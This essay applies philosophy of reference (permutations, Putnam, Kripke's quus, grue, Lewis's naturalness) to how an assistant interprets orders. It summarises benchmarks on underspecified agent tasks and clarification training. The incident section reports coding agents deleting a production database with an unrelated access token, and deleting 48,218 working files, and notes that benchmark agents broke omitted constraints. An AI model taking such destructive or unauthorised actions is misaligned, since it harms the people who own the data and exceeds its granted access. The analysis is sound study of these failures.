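The concession about words is hard to avoid, because a simple method can change what all the names and predicates in a language refer to without changing the truth value of any sentence. Suppose a world contains only two rabbits, Clover and Bramble, and a hutch named Hutch. A permutation is a rule that assigns an object to each object, using every object exactly once. Let the permutation p send Clover to Bramble, Bramble to the hutch, and the hutch to Clover. In the permuted scheme, each name refers to p of its old referent, and each predicate is true of p of the things it used to be true of.

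| Expression | Ordinary scheme | Permuted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Clover" | Clover | Bramble |
| "Bramble" | Bramble | the hutch |
| "Hutch" | the hutch | Clover |
| "is a rabbit" | Clover, Bramble | Bramble, the hutch |
| "is indoors" | Clover | Bramble |
| "is bigger than" | (hutch, Clover), (hutch, Bramble), (Clover, Bramble) | (Clover, Bramble), (Clover, hutch), (Bramble, hutch) |

"Clover is indoors" is true on both schemes. On the ordinary scheme, "Clover" refers to Clover, and "is indoors" applies to Clover. On the permuted scheme, "Clover" refers to Bramble, and "is indoors" applies to Bramble. "Hutch is a rabbit" and "Every rabbit is indoors" are false on both schemes. The exception that makes "Every rabbit is indoors" false is Bramble on the ordinary scheme and the hutch on the permuted one.

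The proof follows the same pattern for any language of this kind and a domain of any size. Suppose a name refers to the object *a* and a predicate has the extension *E*, and let p[*E*] be the collection of everything that p assigns to members of *E*.

1. The sentence that joins the name to the predicate is true on the ordinary scheme if *a* is in *E*, and on the permuted scheme if p(*a*) is in p[*E*]. Since p never sends two objects to the same place, p(*a*) is in p[*E*] exactly when *a* is in *E*. The same reasoning works for pairs, and so for predicates like "is bigger than". "Is identical to" doesn't change at all.
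2. "Not" and "and" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they join, and those haven't changed.
3. An object *x* meets a condition on the ordinary scheme exactly when p(*x*) meets it on the permuted scheme. Every object is p of something, so "everything" and "something" sentences also keep their truth values.

The proof doesn't limit how strange the swap can be. Williams points out that "Aristotle" could refer to a small furry creature near Alpha Centauri. If someone held up a ball and said "that", the word could refer to the Titanic.

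So far this shows only that the sentences keep their actual truth values. Their truth conditions also cover other possible circumstances, where a fixed swap can fail. If "Asa" refers to Beth, the permuted scheme has trouble with a situation in which Asa is running and Beth was never born. Williams replies that one could replace Asa with something that exists in every situation where Asa does, such as a number or the set whose only member is Asa.

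Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, avoided the difficulty by letting the swap vary from one possible world to another. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes his example, the sentence "A cat is on a mat". In any world that has both cats on mats and cherries on trees, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, so the sentence is true. If a world has cats on mats but no cherries on trees, the words keep their usual referents, and the sentence is again true. In all other worlds no cat is on a mat, so the sentence should be false. Putnam ensures this by having "mat" refer to quarks, since nothing sits on a quark. The reinterpreted sentence is therefore true in exactly the same possible worlds as the original. Our world has cats on mats and cherries on trees, so here "cat" refers to cherries.

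Williams shows that whether the ordinary scheme is simpler than the permuted one depends on the interpreter's vocabulary. In English, the axiom "'Asa' refers to Asa" is shorter than one that mentions a permutation. But suppose another language has the name "Fasa" for Asa's permuted counterpart and the single word "fruns" for the permuted counterpart of running. In that language, the strange theory says that "Asa" refers to Fasa and that "runs" is true of whatever fruns, which is as short as the ordinary theory. An interpreter who prefers the ordinary theory for its simplicity therefore needs a reason to measure simplicity in English rather than in the other language. Lewis looked for that reason in the naturalness of properties.

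### Putnam and "just more theory"

Putnam used the possibility of such schemes to argue against what he called metaphysical realism, not to show that "cat" might refer to cherries. On this view, the world is the way it is independently of our theories, so even the best theory people could ever arrive at might be false. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) imagines an ideal theory that agrees with every observation and has every other virtue that scientists look for. The theory is consistent, so by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's it has a model, a collection of objects and an assignment of referents on which all its sentences are true. Putnam then replaces the objects in the model that correspond to observable things with the things themselves. The resulting interpretation makes the theory true and fits everything anyone could observe. If speakers don't intend this interpretation, the realist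 has to say what makes it unintended. If nothing does, the ideal theory is true, and the realist was wrong to say that it might be false.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought that the mathematics made the argument look deeper than it was. A consistent theory has a model, and anyone can copy the model onto the objects of the real world, provided there are enough of them. So the argument would show that almost any consistent theory was true, however poor. (Putnam used other mathematical results too. Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, separates three arguments, of which the permutation argument is one.)

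Lewis traced the trouble to an assumption about how words get their referents. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. If somebody did commit them, the name refers to that person, because words like "murder" already have referents. Putnam's argument treats the whole vocabulary as if people had introduced it this way all at once, so an interpretation only has to make what they say true. That requirement is far too easy to meet, and Lewis concluded that something else must constrain reference.

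Causal facts are the obvious candidate. Clover's presence, not Bramble's, led the household to use the name "Clover", so perhaps that is why the name refers to Clover. Putnam replies that adding a causal theory of reference to everything else we believe is "just adding more theory". The household can add the sentence "Clover is the cause of our using the name 'Clover'", but this sentence is also true on the permuted scheme, where "cause" stands for a permuted relation that holds between Bramble and the household's use of the name. The new sentence excludes the permuted scheme only if "cause" already refers to causation, and Putnam thought that this would take "metaphysical glue".

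Lewis answered that Putnam had misdescribed the constraint. The causal theorist requires that the referent of "Clover" be the thing that actually caused people to use the name, not that the sentence about causes come out true on some interpretation. Bramble isn't that thing, and reinterpreting the word "cause" doesn't change this. Even if nobody had ever stated or believed the causal constraint, it could exclude the permuted scheme.

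Lewis granted that the sceptic would always win the debate, because the sceptic can ask what gives the words in any answer their reference. But the causal theorist's account may still be true, and its words may refer because of the constraint it describes. Lewis thought that the reply about "more theory" appealed to people because they assume that speakers decide how their language works, as Putnam did when he wrote that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". Lewis rejected that assumption, which would make any constraint one more thing that speakers say. He also objected that Putnam exempted philosophers who believe in a supernatural power to grasp objects with the mind, although Putnam thought their view bad science. Lewis couldn't see why grasping a cat called Nana with "noetic rays" should help to settle what her name refers to if holding her in one's hands doesn't.

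Lewis seems right on the narrow point, because a condition can hold without anyone stating it. But this establishes only that a constraint of this kind could settle reference. He thinks that one does because he finds Putnam's conclusion incredible, and this won't persuade a philosopher like Davidson, who had already accepted that reference is inscrutable. A causal constraint would not resolve Quine's original example, because whenever a rabbit causes someone to say "gavagai", its undetached parts are also present and do much of the causing. Lewis doubted that causal links were the constraint he needed, and favoured naturalness instead.

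Putnam's own solution was to give up the realist's account of understanding. If understanding a language means knowing how to verify its sentences, then we already understand "'Cat' refers to cats", and a scheme on which "cat" refers to something else is unintended because we don't intend that. This is close to Quine's advice to take our own words at face value. The drawback is that some questions that look factual, including some in mathematics, may then have answers that depend partly on people's interests and decisions.

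### Kripke's sceptic

Kripke's sceptic considers a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. The sceptic suggests that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have answered 5. Perhaps she meant quus, which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus.

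The sceptic asks what made it the case that she meant plus rather than quus. He agrees that adding 57 to 68 gives 125, and he supposes that her memory is perfect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kripke as placing "no limitations, in particular, no behaviorist limitations" on the facts she may cite, so John Searle's reason for dismissing Quine doesn't apply here. If a difference in her mind settles which she meant, she can answer the sceptic by saying what it is.

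She might cite her dispositions, meaning the answers she would have given if asked. She would have said 125, so she didn't mean quus. The sceptic then replies that some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying, and she isn't disposed to give any answer for those. Her dispositions therefore fit both addition and "skaddition", which matches addition for every pair of numbers she could handle and gives 5 for the rest.

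She could say that she would give the right answer even there if she had a bigger brain and a longer life. Kripke replies that nobody knows what she would do with such a brain. She might go mad, or start to follow a rule like quus. If she adds that she would still be carrying out her present intentions, she assumes what she was trying to explain, because the question was what she intended by "plus".

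Dispositions also include dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose that someone always answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6, and 12 to 6 + 7. The natural description is that he means plus and is bad at it. But if a person's answers determine which function he means, he must be getting some other function right. (Kripke's main complaint is different. He thinks that dispositions tell us what a speaker will say, when what she meant should tell us which answer is justified.)

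The case about very long numbers is less damaging than it looks. The column-by-column method children learn for addition has no step that checks whether a number has reached 57 or any other size. If that method describes what goes on in the woman's head, it gives us a reason to think she would run out of time or paper on a very long sum rather than finish it and get 5. Scientists often idealise in this way, for example by treating gas molecules as if they took up no space. The sceptic can still fairly ask why running out of paper counts as a failure to add, rather than as the point where the function she meant changes. But a physicist could face a similar question about gases and wouldn't usually conclude that there are no facts about gases.

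The woman could appeal instead to an instruction she had in mind. She learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic suggests that by "count" she meant "quount". Quounting a heap gives the same answer as counting it, unless the heap was made by combining two heaps, one of which had at least 57 marbles, in which case the answer is 5. The sceptic can reinterpret any further instruction she gives to explain "count" in the same way.

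A mental image wouldn't settle what a word refers to either. A speaker might picture a green patch whenever she uses the word "green". But the patch could serve as a sample of green things, of green and blue things, or of things that are green until a certain date, and nothing in it shows which. Any instructions for using the patch would need interpreting too.

Appealing to simplicity fails for another reason. Believing the simpler of two hypotheses is sensible when some fact would make one of them true. A doctor who prefers the simpler diagnosis assumes that the patient has one disease or the other. The sceptic claims that no such fact about the woman exists, and a rule for choosing between hypotheses can't create one. The appeal could work against him only if being the simpler candidate were part of what made plus the function she meant.

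She may finally say that meaning plus is a basic state of mind that doesn't consist in anything else, and that she simply knows she is in it. Kripke calls this reply "desperate" but admits that it may be impossible to refute. He finds it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could already contain the right answers to infinitely many sums, and how anyone could know what it contained without working them out. Of these replies, this one is probably the closest to what Searle thought he knew about the word "rabbit". Calling a state mysterious doesn't show that nobody is ever in it, so the argument is weaker here than against the other replies.

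### Grue, and two ways to misread a word

Quus resembles an older example by Nelson Goodman. In one version, something is grue if it is green and the date is before 2100, or it is blue and the date is later. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. Goodman asked why this supports the prediction that emeralds will be green in 2101 rather than the prediction that they will be grue, and therefore blue.

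The emerald example is a case of underdetermination, because people will be able to look at the emeralds in 2101 and see which prediction was wrong. Kripke's sceptic uses the example differently, asking what makes it true now that a speaker's word "green" means green and not grue. The date in the definition of "grue" does little to rule it out, since Goodman pointed out that someone who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". As with Fasa and fruns, which word looks complicated depends on which words one starts with.

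Grue and quus are bent readings, which match the ordinary reading on every case so far but differ from it on others. A permuted scheme keeps the truth value of every sentence, including those nobody has yet said, whereas a bent reading changes some of them. For example, "68 + 57 = 125" is true if "+" means plus and false if it means quus. Bent readings therefore threaten the definite truth conditions that Lewis insisted Karl's sentences had in 1974, when he gave up the reference of single words.

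The two also call for different replies. If a causal constraint works at all, it can stop "cat" from referring to cherries, because cats, not cherries, have prompted people to use the word. It can't exclude grue, because every green thing that has prompted someone to say "green" was also grue. A new case, such as the woman's answer of 125, gives some evidence against quus, though not against similar functions that differ from addition only at larger numbers. But her answer is no evidence against a permuted scheme on which "68", "57" and "125" name other numbers and "+" stands for a correspondingly different operation, since 125 is still the right answer on that scheme.

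## Which of these gaps would change what a faithful assistant does?

A faithful assistant tries to bring about the circumstances in which its instruction counts as carried out. If two readings of "Bring the three rabbits indoors before dark" have the same satisfaction conditions, an assistant that carries out the order on one reading also carries it out on the other. If the conditions differ, there is some possible evening on which the assistant satisfies one reading and fails the other. The gaps described so far divide like this:

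| Treatment of the order | Example | Do the satisfaction conditions change? | Could a clarifying question help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gap | Three rabbits are in the garden and three in the kitchen | Often | Yes |
| Part-for-whole translation | "Rabbit" means "undetached rabbit part", and other words change to match | No | No |
| Permuted scheme | Every name and predicate changes its referents together | No | No |
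| Bent reading | "Indoors" means something different on extremely cold nights | Yes, on those nights | Yes, for any case that somebody thinks of |

### The rabbit order on four readings

With three rabbits in the garden hutch and three in the kitchen, the two readings of the order require the assistant to move different animals in opposite directions. The assistant can find out which reading the principal meant by asking one question. The ill rabbit is a less obvious case. The assistant would carry out the order whether it brought that rabbit in with the others or brought it in and shut it in a separate room, but the principal would much prefer the separate room. If the assistant asked, it would get a further instruction rather than an explanation of the first one. So a good assistant sometimes has to work out what order the principal would have given if they had remembered the ill rabbit.

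Translating a word as referring to parts instead of wholes doesn't change what would satisfy the instruction, because in Quine's deviant manual the translations of "indoors" and the counting words also change to match. Asking the principal which they meant doesn't help, because their answer can be retranslated in the same way.

A permuted scheme looks more dangerous, but the assistant still follows the order by bringing in the same three rabbits. Suppose they are Clover, Bramble and Thistle, and a permutation sends Clover to Bramble, Bramble to Thistle, Thistle to the hutch, and the hutch to Clover, while leaving everything else, including the assistant, unchanged. On the permuted scheme, "rabbit" is true of Bramble, Thistle and the hutch, so the order sounds like a request to carry in the hutch. But "brings indoors" has changed as well. The assistant now "brings indoors" the hutch by bringing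 in Thistle, Thistle by bringing in Bramble, and Bramble by bringing in Clover.

| What the assistant carries in | Ordinary scheme | Permuted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Clover, Bramble, Thistle | All three "rabbits" are in, so the order is satisfied | All three "rabbits" are in, so the order is satisfied |
| Clover, Bramble | Thistle is missing | The hutch is missing |
| Bramble, Thistle, the hutch | Clover is missing | Bramble is missing |

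An order is about something that hasn't happened yet, so the scheme has to give the right result whatever happens that evening. It does, because the same rabbits and hutch exist whatever the assistant decides, and the swap applies in every outcome. If one of them would not exist in some outcome, the scheme needs the refinements that Putnam and Williams supplied.

The result depends on changing the whole language at once. An assistant that took "rabbit" to include the hutch, but understood "bring indoors" in the usual way, would bring in the hutch too, an ordinary misunderstanding that the principal could correct. The change must also cover the assistant's thoughts, because Boisvert and Ludwig require an obedient assistant to act with the intention of carrying out the order. If the permuted scheme applies to the sentence in which the assistant forms that intention, the intention is fulfilled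 in the same circumstances as before. If the assistant asks, "By 'the rabbits', do you mean Clover, Bramble and Thistle?", the principal will say yes, which is the correct answer on both schemes.

As an example of a bent reading, suppose "indoors" means inside a building when the temperature is above −15 °C, and inside a hutch when it is colder. The household has never had a night that cold, so this reading fits every past use of the word. On the first night at −16 °C, an assistant following it leaves the rabbits in the hutch and treats the job as done. This time, the principal would see the difference at a glance.

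A question helps here if somebody thinks to ask it. If the principal answers "Even at −16?" with "Especially at −16", she rules out this reading, but not another that departs from the ordinary meaning at −20. Nobody could ask about every such reading, and Kripke's sceptic would reinterpret the words of the answer too. But the assistant only has to know what to do tonight. Unlike with the ordinary gaps, the principal hadn't left anything open, and she would say that the order had covered cold nights all along.

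### What it would cost to accept that reference is inscrutable

If a permuted scheme makes no difference to when the order counts as carried out, perhaps everyone could accept, as Davidson did, that no fact settles what "Clover" refers to. In *The price of inscrutability*, Williams (2007) asks what would go wrong if we did. He distinguishes this extreme inscrutability, on which a word might refer to anything, from the moderate kind in Quine's example, where every candidate is closely related to rabbits.

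Williams finds several quick objections to the extreme view unconvincing. The view is hard to believe, but so are others that philosophers defend seriously, and Davidson did believe it. Nor does it undermine itself by assuming an "intended" scheme whose existence it denies, because its argument needs only the claim that whenever some scheme fits the sentences, a permuted version fits them too. Williams takes more seriously the objection that understanding a word involves having a belief about what it refers to. On the extreme view, speakers would then have to hold beliefs that they themselves thought were neither definitely true nor definitely false. But it is controversial whether understanding involves such beliefs, and he thinks a defender of inscrutability can answer the objection even if it does.

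He thinks the real problem is with reasoning, because reasoning takes time. Suppose the principal says at noon, "Clover has a torn ear," and at six, "Clover should come in first." The assistant concludes that a rabbit with a torn ear should come in first. On one permuted scheme, "Clover" refers to Bramble, and on another it refers to the hutch. A spliced scheme could apply the first to everything anyone says before three o'clock and the second to everything after that. At any given moment, the spliced scheme preserves the truth conditions of every sentence in the language, so it fits the sentences as well as the ordinary scheme does. If fitting the sentences is the only test, no fact settles whether "Clover" kept the same referent from noon until six.

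The spliced scheme prevents a defender of inscrutability from saying that "Clover" refers to the same thing at noon and at six, whatever that thing is. Without the splice, the defender could say so, because uncertainty about the referent on each occasion doesn't by itself imply uncertainty about whether the two match.

The assistant's inference seems to depend on the match. "The bank is muddy" and "The bank has lent me money" don't imply that something muddy has lent me money, because "bank" means something different in each sentence. Williams argues that reasoning is in good logical standing only if its words keep their referents throughout. On the extreme view, then, no reasoning would definitely be in good standing. He concludes that the extreme view is false, because some reasoning surely is in good standing.

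This is a good reason to want something to fix reference, but it doesn't show that the assistant will fetch the wrong rabbit. The spliced scheme preserves the truth conditions of each premise and the conclusion at the time when it is said, so the inference still won't lead from truths to a falsehood. The assistant does lose the usual explanation of why it was entitled to rely on the inference. A defender of inscrutability might restore that explanation by requiring that referents not change from one moment to the next. But the defender would then be admitting that fitting the sentences is not the only test, and would find it hard to refuse other tests, such as naturalness, that could exclude permuted schemes altogether.

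### Why care about reference, if there is a fact about it?

Even if something settles that "Clover" refers to Clover, we can still ask why anyone should be interested in that relation between words and things, when many others would give the same truth conditions. Gamester and Williams (2022), in *Radical parochialism about reference*, separate this question from the worry that there is no fact about reference. According to the view they call radical parochialism, "Clover" definitely refers to Clover, but our theories of language use reference rather than some permuted relation only because of our own habits and interests. Causal constraints and naturalness can't refute this view, since a parochialist can accept them as correct accounts of what "refers" picks out.

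They imagine a community, the Permutes, who speak a language much like English except that their word "refers" picks out a permuted relation. A Permute who says "'Clover' refers to Bramble" is therefore saying something true in their language. If a Permute and an English speaker argued about this, they would be like two people who measure a table, one in feet and the other in metres, and can't agree whether its length is "really" 6.6 or 2. A Permute household would still get its rabbits in every evening as reliably as any other household.

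Hartry Field, who gave the classic argument for this view in 1975, thought it unexciting. Physicists could use the word "force" for force multiplied by kinetic energy, and adjust their equations, without losing anything. Gamester and Williams reply that this example is too mild, because force multiplied by kinetic energy is plausibly a real physical quantity too. They compare the Permutes to people who do physics with "shadow-mass", which a region of space has now if something with that mass was there exactly five minutes ago. Shadow-physics would correctly predict how things move, but few people would say that physicists use mass instead only out of habit. Gamester and Williams think it would be equally shocking if our interest in reference were only a habit.

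Their answer depends on what talk of reference is for. If any scheme with the right truth conditions would serve its purposes, radical parochialism is true. A more demanding purpose could rule it out, but someone would have to say what that purpose is and why we should accept it.

Working out when an order has been carried out is a thin purpose in this sense, and the Permutes' theory is as good as ours for it. Explaining how the assistant manages to carry out the order may be a richer purpose. We can say that the principal once held up Clover and said "This is Clover," and that the assistant can now find the right animal because it has met the thing the name refers to. A Permute's explanation is less direct. The name "refers" to Bramble, the permutation assigns Bramble to Clover, and the assistant has met Clover. That looks more like shadow-physics than like a change from feet to metres,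 although a determined parochialist would say that the explanation only looks indirect from our point of view.

Inscrutability and parochialism, then, give the principal no reason to expect a different result from the same order, because both concern how to explain the assistant's success.

### Removing information from tasks

The gaps that cause problems for AI systems in practice do change the result, and researchers have begun to create them deliberately to measure the damage. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started with workplace, programming and tool-use tasks from three existing benchmarks. A language model identified removable pieces of each instruction, which concerned the goal, constraints, inputs or background. It rated how much the agent would need each piece and how easily the agent could guess it. Deleting one or two pieces produced an underspecified version of the task.

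The researchers then sorted the versions by running agents on each one several times. A version was "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed, "divergent" if they sometimes succeeded but reached different results, and "benign" if they reliably worked out what was missing. This is close to sorting gaps by their satisfaction conditions, except that it also depends on how well the agents guess. The researchers discarded versions that had become different tasks. Deleting the ages from "Find all users between 18 and 34", for example, leaves a clear instruction to find all users.

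The final set has 285 versions, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On the tool-use tasks, five models solved 87 to 100 per cent of the originals but only 39 to 47 per cent of the underspecified versions. When they could question a simulated user who knew the original instruction, they solved 65 to 78 per cent of the underspecified versions.

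The size of the first drop partly reflects how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept original tasks that their reference models could solve, then made sure that agents had always failed on half of the tool-use versions. How often the models asked questions is more informative. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked the user a question in 97 per cent of its attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50 per cent. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 per cent and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are no longer the newest, so the differences between them matter less than the finding that a model could be good at the work and bad at noticing what it hadn't been told.

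Agents also adjusted to what they were told about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when its instructions described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive who did not want interruptions. The work was less complete with the executive, but each question improved it more.

### Goals, context and constraints

To compare kinds of gap more systematically, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version stated everything, and the other six made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for example, one ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary instead of an exact line count, and the version with a missing goal named the file without saying what to produce. Five models tried every version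 three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that feed a model its information and run its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

The benchmark gives separate scores for finishing the intended task and for keeping to the intended constraints. A run succeeds only if the agent does both. The figures are percentages.

| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if questions had been answered |
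|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

An agent that doesn't know the goal usually fails to finish, so the principal can see that something is wrong. When the request left out a constraint, agents finished slightly more often than when they had been told everything, and every run that finished broke a rule. In one scheduling task, the researchers deleted the request's prohibition on accessing certain protected information.

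It would be harsh to call those agents unfaithful, because they satisfied the order they received and the benchmark scored them against a fuller order they hadn't seen. But this is the problem of the ill rabbit on a larger scale, and the principal suffers the damage whether or not the agents were unfaithful.

The last column of the table is an estimate, because nobody answered the agents' questions. For each run in which an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the fully stated task. This assumes that the answer would have supplied all the missing information and that the agent would then have done as well as if it had known everything from the start. Real answers would probably help less. Even with this generous assumption, asking hardly helps with missing constraints, mainly because agents seldom ask about them. When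 an agent can already see how to finish the task, little prompts it to consider whether someone would object.

Asking about a missing goal helps much more. Agents did worse with no goal than with an ambiguous one, but by the estimate they would do better with no goal if they could ask, because they would notice the gap more often. Pu and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced details with vague phrases instead of deleting them. A phrase like "the file" sometimes led an agent to settle confidently on the wrong file, when a blank might have made it stop. An obvious omission may therefore be safer than a vague hint when the principal is available to answer.

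How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. They asked in about 27 per cent of the underspecified runs in NullClaw, compared with 9 to 11 per cent in the other three harnesses. All of these rates are far below those on the tool-use tasks in *LHAW*, probably in part because *LHAW* gave its agents a special tool for asking the user. Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success when everything was stated, but the lowest average success when something wasn't.

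Neither benchmark could include a permuted scheme as another kind of gap, because the scoring programs check files, final states and records of what the agent did, and a permuted scheme changes none of them. A bent reading would be easy to add by including a case where it differs from the ordinary one.

### Training a model to ask

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't work very well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about financial tables. A typical ambiguous question asks for the amount of a company's operating loss carryforward when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. Asked directly, the model always answered without seeking clarification. When the prompt let it choose, it asked for clarification on 33 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 41 per cent of the clear ones, which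 is worse than chance at telling them apart.

They trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various responses and adjusts towards those that earn a higher reward. They rewarded it for its final answer, for knowing when to ask, and for asking something useful. The reward for knowing when to ask was 0.3 if the model asked about an ambiguous question, −0.3 if it failed to ask about an ambiguous question or asked about a clear one, and 0 if it answered a clear question without asking.

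To measure whether a query was useful, Li and colleagues used a second copy of the model that they kept fixed during training. They compared the probability it gave to the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

If the model asks "Which year?" and the user says "2019", the correct figure becomes much more probable, and the question earns a reward. "Could you tell me more?" might get a reply that doesn't change that probability. The second copy stays fixed so that the measure of usefulness doesn't shift as the model learns.

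After training, the model asked for clarification on 87 per cent of the ambiguous questions, but also on 26 per cent of the clear ones. Its answers improved a lot for a small model. Their overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795, compared with 0.312 when the model was asked directly and 0.581 after training on example conversations alone.

The user in this training was another language model, and a wrong answer about a table does no lasting harm. The training didn't cover how an agent with access to files should decide whether to ask before it takes steps it can't undo. The method also needs someone to mark which questions are ambiguous and what the right answers are. People can do that for ordinary gaps but not for a permuted scheme, because the same answer is right on both schemes and no reply would make that answer more probable.

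### A deleted database and 48,000 deleted files

An agent that does serious damage may have misread what its instructions required or allowed, or it may have understood them correctly and made a mistake in carrying them out. Two incidents in 2026 show why this difference matters.

On 24 April, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across login details that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the command, which deleted the data in nine seconds.

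When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". A model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but Railway's account matches this one on the important points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Railway later recovered the data.

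The agent made a factual mistake about the volume, which served the live system, and it could have looked this up. There is no sign that it misunderstood the word "staging", which it and Crane would have defined the same way.

The more serious mistake came earlier, when the agent interpreted a task in the staging environment as permission to remove whatever was in the way. Even if the volume had held only test data, the agent would have deleted something nobody had asked it to delete. Asking "May I delete this volume?" would have closed that gap in a few seconds.

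The company's rules should have prompted the question. The agent quoted one that prohibited guessing, which needed no interpretation, and another that prohibited running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of files, and deleting a volume is not a git command, so the second rule didn't literally apply. Its author hadn't anticipated this case, just as the rule-makers hadn't anticipated the flying wedge. Any sensible person would still have extended the rule to deleting a volume, which is far worse than the cases it mentioned, but the agent did so only after the data was gone.

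Railway's remedy can work even when an agent misinterprets its instructions. According to Abdelwahab, deletions through the interface the agent used had taken effect immediately, but they now wait 48 hours, during which the customer can undo them. The token also gave access to everything in the account, although Crane had created it to manage web addresses. A token limited to that job would have made the agent's misreading harmless.

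The other incident rests on thinner evidence, a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* summarises the post, and the same outlet's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes the file deletion as alleged. A developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a series of repairs to software for analysing stock options. The agent was to make and test the repairs on copies of the relevant files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last involved clearing out an old test copy, and the agent deleted 48,218 of the developer's working files along with about 7,300 that it was supposed to remove.

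The old test copy contained 614 junctions. A Windows junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder somewhere else, and these led back to the working files. So a path through a junction in the copy and a path among the originals were two names for the same file. The agent deleted what it found under the first set of names, apparently without recognising that the second set referred to the same files.

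If the report is accurate, this was a fault of execution. "Leave the originals alone" was clear, and the agent seems to have understood it, since it told the developer straight away that it had broken something. What the names referred to was also determinate, because Windows records where each junction leads, and the agent could have read that record before deleting anything. Asking the developer whether to spare the originals would not have helped, because the developer had already said to.

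## How is reference magnetism supposed to fix what words pick out?

If the only test of an interpretation is how well it fits what people say, permuted schemes and many bent readings pass. Lewis added a second test, which concerns the candidate referents rather than the speakers. He thought a property that groups things that really are alike is a better candidate for what a word means than one that groups things at random. The name "reference magnetism" comes from picturing properties of the first kind as attracting words.

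### Natural and gerrymandered properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, uses "property" for any class of possible things. The class of all rabbits is a property, and so is the class consisting of one particular rabbit, the Titanic and every spoon. So any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Counting shared properties therefore can't explain why two rabbits are more alike than a rabbit and a spoon.

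Lewis singles out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property are alike in some respect, and natural properties are also the ones that affect what a thing can cause. He took the idea from the philosopher D. M. Armstrong, who believed in universals, features wholly present in each thing that has them. Armstrong thought there were only as many universals as are needed to explain real resemblances and causal powers. Lewis was willing to accept universals, but he was equally willing to take it as a basic fact that some classes are natural, or that some things resemble each other, so long as the difference between natural properties and the rest was objective and preferably came in degrees.

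Lewis put the basic properties of physics, such as mass and charge, at the top of the scale. This looks awkward for a theory of what words mean, because people had words for sticks, cats and stars long before anyone had a word for the properties of quarks. In his 1984 paper on Putnam, Lewis suggested that chains of definitions connect less natural properties to the perfectly natural ones. The chains are long for cats and puddles, but far longer for random classes. He didn't say how to measure the length of a chain. *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism* (Janssen-Lauret and MacBride 2019) quotes a 1983 letter in which he explained that he had no theory of the simplicity of definitions.

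Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains how to measure naturalness. The measure uses a language whose only predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, with some logical vocabulary such as "and", "not", "everything" and "is identical to". The longer a property's shortest definition in that language, the less natural the property is. Length is perhaps measured by counting connectives. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, defining the property of having both takes one "and", so that property is one step less natural.

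Objects can be more or less eligible too. Lewis compares his cat, Bruce, with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind Bruce. The density and chemical composition of the matter change abruptly where Bruce ends, but not much changes at the edge of the chunk.

### Balancing fit and eligibility

Lewis credits the proposal to Gary Merrill, who sent him a draft in 1978. Merrill, who wasn't a realist himself, argued that realists should answer Putnam by requiring predicates to stand for genuine relations in the world. According to Janssen-Lauret and MacBride, Lewis wrote back, "I like your reply to Putnam".

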